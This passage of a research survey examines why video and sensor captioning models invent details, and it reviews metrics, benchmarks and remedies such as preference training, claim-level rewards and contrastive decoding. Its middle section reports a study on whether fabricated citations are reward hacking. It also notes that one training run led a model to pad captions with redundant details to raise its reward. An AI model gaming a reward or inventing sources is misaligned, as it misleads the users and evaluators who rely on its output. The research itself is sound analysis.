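| Says "blue", and so does the reference (40% of cases) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Says "blue", but the reference names another colour (60%) | 0.54 | 0.83 |
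| Average for always saying "blue" | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| "A man shakes a bottle" | 0.58 | 0.91 |

BLEU-4 strongly favours guessing the colour. Even a wrong colour scores nearly as well as no colour, because BLEU penalizes the shorter sentence. ROUGE-L slightly favours leaving the colour out, but would favour "blue" if a little under half of the references used it. VidCapQA scores a wrong answer the same as an "unknown", so guessing can raise a caption's score but not lower it. In ARGUS, by contrast, an unsupported sentence raises the hallucination cost, while leaving the detail out does not.

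These scores affect models because developers use them to decide what to train and release. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work by Kalai and colleagues, describes a test of four frontier models on 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers had each model answer every question twice and decline to answer if its two responses disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too. A developer who compared the two versions of GPT-5 by accuracy alone would choose the original, which gave about three times as many wrong answers.

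Training on preference ratings can also encourage models to state details that the input does not show. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and model judges tend to give longer answers higher scores and miss subtle errors. If developers train a captioning model on such ratings, "a blue bottle" may score higher than "a bottle" whenever the rater doesn't check the colour.

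This evidence doesn't prove that scoring causes the guesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which summarizes research by Kalai and colleagues, argues that evaluations set the wrong incentives but accepts that they don't directly cause hallucinations. Naboulsi (2026) looked for a more direct link in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. A fake citation can do this because it looks real until someone checks it.

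Naboulsi put 900 questions to 12 versions of open models, some from before post-training and some from after. Post-training is the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The rate of fake citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained versions than in the others. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

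But a prediction that Naboulsi registered in advance failed. If rewards were driving the behaviour, post-training should have increased fake citations most where the pressure to invent them was greatest, and it didn't. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because models that had only learned to follow instructions would also supply citations when asked. To settle this, researchers would have to change the reward during training. The same doubt applies to video. ARGUS told models to describe each clip "in great detail", so a model that invents a detail may be following that instruction, regardless of how its training was scored.

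Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) object in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that better incentives wouldn't be enough, because models can't reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In the studies of factual questions they reviewed, a model's confidence separated the two with an AUC of about 0.70 to 0.85. In a simulation with an AUC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. A developer may therefore accept some false answers to keep the correct ones, even when tests are well designed.

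The bottle example is an extreme case of this. The model's confidence in "blue" is 40% for every bottle, which matches how often it is right but doesn't distinguish the blue bottles from the others. The model can therefore only keep all its guesses or drop them all. Dropping them would lose correct answers to factual questions, but it would not make a description of sensor data less faithful, because the data don't support the colour even when the guess is right.

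Confident misreadings are harder to fix. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that declining to answer can't correct errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world. If Gemini 3.1 Pro was confident that the wall-wiping clip showed two people, it would have described two people even with full credit for "cannot tell".

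## Why have better models and training not removed the problem?

Developers can try to reduce hallucinated details during training, while the model is writing, or after it has finished. Every remedy needs some way to tell true details from invented ones, and the remedy can't work better than that check.

### Training on preferences

In preference training, a person or a model compares two descriptions of the same recording and picks the better one. One version of the open model LLaVA-NeXT-Video learned from such pairs through direct preference optimization, which minimizes

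loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred description and l is the rejected one. p₀ is the model's probability for a description before this training, and p is its current probability. β is a fixed setting, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred description gains more probability, relative to its starting point, than the rejected one.

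The formula compares whole descriptions, so it doesn't identify which words are false. For example, the rejected description might be "A man shakes a red bottle beside an open window" and the preferred one "A man shakes a bottle." If the window was real and only the colour was wrong, the model may learn not to guess colours, but it may also learn not to mention windows.

Rawal and colleagues found with ARGUS that LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a lower hallucination cost with this training than without it (45% against 59%). Its omission cost with the training was 85%, but the training would be responsible for that only if the original version had left out less. Gong and colleagues measured omission costs of 82% to 84% for five other open systems, so 85% isn't unusual.

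Training can also target false details directly. MCML's *When Vision AI Hallucinates Details* (2026) describes FINER-Tuning, which teaches image models to reject claims with one small mismatch, such as a wrong colour or "behind" instead of "next to". The training improved leading models' scores on the researchers' own test and on other hallucination tests without harming their general visual skills. However, rejecting someone else's false claim is easier than writing a long description with no false claims.

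### Rewarding individual claims

Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, score each claim in a caption separately. Their method, CuRe, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes eight captions for a video, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scoring has four steps:

1. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, splits the caption into claims and sorts them into visual categories.
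2. The same large model checks each claim against the video.
3. It matches the supported claims with claims from a reference caption, which Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote.
4. A program turns the counts into a reward.

For each category, let C be the number of claims in the caption, S the number that the video supports, M the number that also match the reference, and R the number of claims in the reference. Then

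precision = [M + 0.5 × (S − M)] / C

recall = (M + 0.5 × E) / (R + 0.5 × E)

E is the number of supported claims that the reference lacks (S − M), up to a limit of R − M. Without this limit, the model learned to raise its recall by piling up true but redundant details. The program averages each measure over the categories, then calculates

reward = 0.7 × precision + 0.3 × recall

and subtracts a penalty for excessive length.

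CuRe gives half credit to a true claim that matches nothing in the reference, so it avoids treating every detail missing from the reference as a hallucination. But adding such a claim can still lower the model's reward. Suppose the reference has five claims in one category, and the model's caption matches four of them. The table shows the reward for stopping there and for adding two more claims, before any length penalty.

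| Caption | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four matching claims | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| The same, plus two true details that the reference lacks | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| The same, plus two false details | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

In this example, a true detail that Gemini left out lowers the reward about half as much as an invented one. The reward therefore favours details that Gemini would mention, not just true ones.

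Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model, to imitate 78,144 captions by Gemini 3.0 Pro, then trained it further with different rewards on 8,000 videos. They tested the results on DREAM-1K, which compares the events in a caption with a human-written description, and on VCapsBench, in which a language model answers questions from the caption alone.

| Training | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | VCapsBench inconsistency | VCapsBench coverage |
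|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.4% | 38.3% | 14.3% | 71.5% |
| Imitation only | 31.4% | 38.8% | 16.8% | 77.5% |
| Imitation, then one score for the whole caption | 36.5% | 38.4% | 15.7% | 77.3% |
| Imitation, then claim scores without half credit | 42.0% | 36.0% | 16.6% | 78.0% |
| Imitation, then CuRe | 48.2% | 36.3% | 13.8% | 78.6% |

Training the model to imitate captions from Gemini, a stronger model, increased its coverage but also its inconsistency, probably because it learned to write in as much detail as Gemini without learning to see as much. Splitting captions into claims and using the plain claim scores barely changed the inconsistency. The full CuRe reward lowered it to 13.8%, slightly below the original model's 14.3%.

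That small drop in inconsistency came with a slight rise in the number of errors. The published figures show that inconsistency is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the caption allows the language model to answer. Out of every 100 questions, the original model's captions led to 61.3 right answers and 10.2 wrong ones, and left 28.5 unanswered. CuRe's captions led to 67.8 right answers and 10.8 wrong ones, and left 21.4 unanswered. The captions became much more informative and a little more reliable per detail, but a reader would find about as many false details in each one as before.

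The gain on DREAM-1K was larger. In one of its cartoon clips, the original model mistook the lines drawn around a falling sack for spraying water and wrote that SpongeBob was getting drenched. After CuRe training, the model described the sack and the lines and did not mention water.

CuRe uses a model to check claims, so the checker's mistakes become part of the training. If Qwen3-VL-235B also mistook one person's two hands for two people, it would mark the claims about the second person as supported, and if Gemini made the same mistake, those claims would earn full credit. Shared mistakes are more likely because Qwen3-VL-235B comes from the same family as the model being trained. It is also expensive to run. Gao and colleagues tried only one model as the captioner.

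*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) also reports gains from rewarding visual evidence. Its model, Argos, scored over 20% higher than its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on CounterCurate, a test of image understanding. Video-R1, a reasoning model, gained only about 5% on that test and did worse than the base model elsewhere, so training a model to reason doesn't reliably make it more faithful.

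### Subtracting the language prior

Contrastive decoding needs no training. It changes how a finished model chooses each word, by comparing the model's predictions with and without a usable recording. The version for images, visual contrastive decoding, gives each possible next word y the score

score(y) = (1 + α) × log p(y | x) − α × log p(y | x′)

where x is the real input, x′ is the same input with the image blurred by noise, and both include the text so far. The setting α controls the strength of the correction. A word that the model would predict even from noise loses points, and a word that depends on the image gains them. To keep odd words from winning, the method considers only those whose normal probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely word's.

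Suppose that, for the blurry video of a woman picking up a stapler, the model's language prior favours "cup" by 60 to one and the visual evidence favours "stapler" by 20 to one. The combined odds are three to one for "cup", so the model would normally write "cup". If x′ removes all the visual evidence and α is 1, contrastive decoding counts that evidence twice. Its factor of 20 becomes 20², or 400, and the odds become 400 to 60, or almost seven to one, in favour of "stapler".

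The same arithmetic shows where contrastive decoding fails. If the model misreads a clip so that the visual evidence favours a wrong word by five to one, the method raises this to 25 to one and makes the error more likely. It also does not help when the recording has no bearing on a detail. Motion data fit a blue bottle and a red one equally well, so the factor is one, and squaring it changes nothing. The model would still write "blue" as often as before. Running the model twice for each word also roughly doubles the computation.

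Tests of remedies for video hallucinations often provide little evidence about long descriptions. The evaluation in *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* requires 2,361 answers to fixed-option questions but only 302 free descriptions, and it checks just one event in each. *SmartSight*, which also proposes a remedy, adds that caption-based tests usually don't measure how much a remedy weakens a model's general understanding. A model could score better on these tests by becoming too cautious to be useful.

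### Checking objects and rewriting the caption

In *ProCap*, Das Adhikary and colleagues correct the captioning model's output without changing the model. The system takes key frames from a video and captions each one separately. The YOLOv8 object detector then lists the objects it finds in each frame, and the system removes words from the captions that the detections don't support. A language model combines the corrected sentences into one caption.

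The system also adds important objects that the caption left out. It ranks each detected object by

prominence = A × (P + D − P × D)

A is the average share of the picture that the object fills, P is the share of frames that contain it, and D reflects its distance from other objects. In a video of a mother and baby, the detection labelled "person" scored 0.236 and a dining table scored 0.016. If the caption omits a high-ranking object, the language model rewrites it to include that object, and the check repeats.

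For that video, the caption began as "A newborn baby is seen inside a hospital room" and ended as "A mother cradles her newborn baby while sitting at a table in the hospital." The detector can confirm a person and a table, but not that the woman is the baby's mother or that the room is in a hospital. One of the frame captions had placed the scene in a kitchen. Two other ProCap captions also include details that an object detector can't verify. One mentions someone's brother, and the other says that a footballer scored the "opening" goal.

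Das Adhikary and colleagues had 110 people rate captions of 100 clips for completeness and for inconsistency, which covered anything false or unsupported. They used mPLUG-2, an older captioning model, as the comparison.

| ProCap version | Completeness rating | Inconsistency rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short caption, one pass | +48% | −35% |
| Long caption, one pass | +48% | −45% |
| Repeated rewriting | +37% | −30% |

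These are changes in average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, so a 45% drop doesn't mean 45% fewer hallucinated details. Repeated rewriting, the main new feature, did worse than a single pass on both measures. In each round, the language model has to fit another object into the sentence, which gives it another chance to invent a connection.

The automatic results are less favourable. They measure "temporal inconsistency", the share of long-lasting objects that the caption omits, so they don't count invented objects. ProCap's temporal inconsistency was about 3% lower than mPLUG-2's in one of four comparisons and 8% to 13% higher in the other three. The evidence that ProCap reduces hallucination therefore rests on the human ratings, which compare it with a baseline far weaker than current models.

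### Corrections from users

A user who notices an invented detail can tell the model about it. In *Gensors*, Liu, Fiannaca and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people to set up AI monitors for their home cameras by describing what to look for. One woman's monitor, meant to judge whether her desk was cluttered, reported a stuffed animal that wasn't there. She added "Ps: I don't have stuffed animals" to her instructions. The study doesn't report whether this worked.

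Even if it did, the instruction would only make one detail less likely. It wouldn't help the model recognize the object it had mistaken for a toy, which it might call a cushion next time. It could also make the model overlook a real toy that a visiting child had left behind. The woman could correct the error only because she was at the desk, but people mostly need a monitor when they are elsewhere. She and another participant wanted the system to draw a box around the supposed object, which would at least have shown them what the model was misreading.

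The monitors also gave different verdicts on nearly identical images. Three participants took this as a sign that the model was unsure, and one of them counted the verdicts over several runs to see which was more common. The researchers suggest automating this with a majority vote. Voting can remove occasional errors, but not those the model makes every time.

Telling a model in general terms to stay within the evidence doesn't require knowing the truth in advance. In the audit of sensor explanations, such a prompt reduced overreach by around 40% but didn't eliminate it.

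### What newer models still get wrong

Models have become much better at reporting what they can observe directly. *HalluWorld*, published by Liu and colleagues in May 2026, tests them in simulated worlds. One set of worlds uses rooms on a grid, with objects, doors, fire and floods. Another uses long records of someone working at a computer terminal. The table shows error rates for two older models and two of the strongest models tested.

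| Model | Grid: directly observed | Grid: memory | Grid: prediction | Terminal: directly observed | Terminal: not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.9% | 39.0% | 30.9% | 61.9% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 17.2% | 29.0% | 35.2% | 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 1.7% | 3.8% | 25.2% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.3% | 0.9% | 23.1% |

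Memory questions ask about earlier observations, such as an object in a room that the model has left. The last column covers questions that the record doesn't settle, where the right answer is to say so. Between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.5, errors about directly observed facts in the terminal almost disappeared, but the rate of unjustified definite answers fell by only a little over half. Part of the improvement comes from more computing time, because the newer models could use about 16,000 tokens for reasoning, while the older ones had only 256 tokens for their answers.

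More reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.6's errors about directly observed facts in the grid from 3.7% to 1.7%, but it left memory errors at 3.8% and raised prediction errors from 20.1% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that prediction gives a model more room to invent plausible intermediate steps.

The model receives all of these worlds as text, so "directly observed" means that the answer is written in the prompt. Reading that a room contains one person is much easier than counting the people in a video.

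*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, including some with images. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The highest score on that stricter measure was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

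Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. A model can only reason about what its encoder passes on, so if the encoder loses a detail such as the faint steam above a mug, longer reasoning can't recover it.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if reviewers thought getting it wrong would look absurd. This selection favours whatever the models of spring 2026 were worst at, so the 73% doesn't show how often models err in ordinary use. Still, *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

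Some visual errors recur across repeated attempts and across different companies' models. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a question about whether the chains in a photo of horses pulling ploughs are carrying the load. The chains are taut, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that they hung slack. Neither a majority vote nor a second company's model would have caught this error. Elorian chose its published examples to show failures, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

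These three tests use still images. For video, CaptionBench is better evidence about recent models. Its annotators rejected about a third of the overviews that six models wrote in August 2026. Making models larger has not, on its own, reliably reduced hallucination. In ARGUS, Gemini 2.0 Pro had a higher hallucination cost than the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash (48% against 41%). In *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding* (2025), the preference-trained version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video had an overall accuracy of 45% with 7 billion parameters and 47% with 34 billion.

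### Would better encoders solve the rest?

The results on easy images suggest that most remaining errors are errors of perception, which better encoders should reduce. CaptionBench supports this for video, since factual errors there were far more common than unsupported inferences. The wall-wiping clip contained all the information Gemini 3.1 Pro needed to tell that both hands belonged to one person.

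However, an encoder that captured each frame more accurately wouldn't prevent every perception error. *ELV-Halluc* tests for errors that arise when a model reads individual frames correctly but combines them into the wrong event. Gong and colleagues also found that skill at understanding video didn't guarantee faithfulness. Of the systems they compared, EVA had the best scores on two tests of long-video understanding but did poorly on ELV-Halluc and on VideoHallucer's questions about false details.

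An experiment with less visual input suggests the same conclusion. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) reports a video model's ARGUS costs before and after discarding 90% of its visual tokens with each of four methods.

| Visual tokens kept | Hallucination cost | Omission cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | 73% |
| 10% (range across the four methods) | 52–56% | 76–81% |

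With only a tenth of the visual tokens, the model's descriptions omitted more but contained about as much hallucinated detail as before. If missing visual information were the main cause of hallucination, the amount should have clearly increased. However, the methods for removing tokens are designed to keep the most useful ones, so the model may have lost less than 90% of the visual information.

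The other explanation is that people ask models, both in tests and in ordinary use, for details that the input can't supply. ARGUS asked for great detail, and in CaptionBench models made camera errors much more often when they had to fill in a camera field. HalluWorld shows that a model can become almost perfect at reading what is there and still give a definite answer when the evidence is insufficient. Developers have little reason to train this habit away when scoring rewards guesses.

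Poor perception probably explains most of the remaining errors in video, if perception includes how a model combines frames as well as how well it sees each one. The demand for detail adds to these errors, because a model that has to mention the camera must make a claim about something it perceives badly. With wearable sensors, a better encoder could solve only part of the problem. It could help a model tell picking up a cup from scratching an ear, if the movements differ enough for the sensor to register. But it couldn't supply the cup's colour, so the model will keep guessing the colour unless its training captions, instructions and scoring all allow it to write just "a cup".
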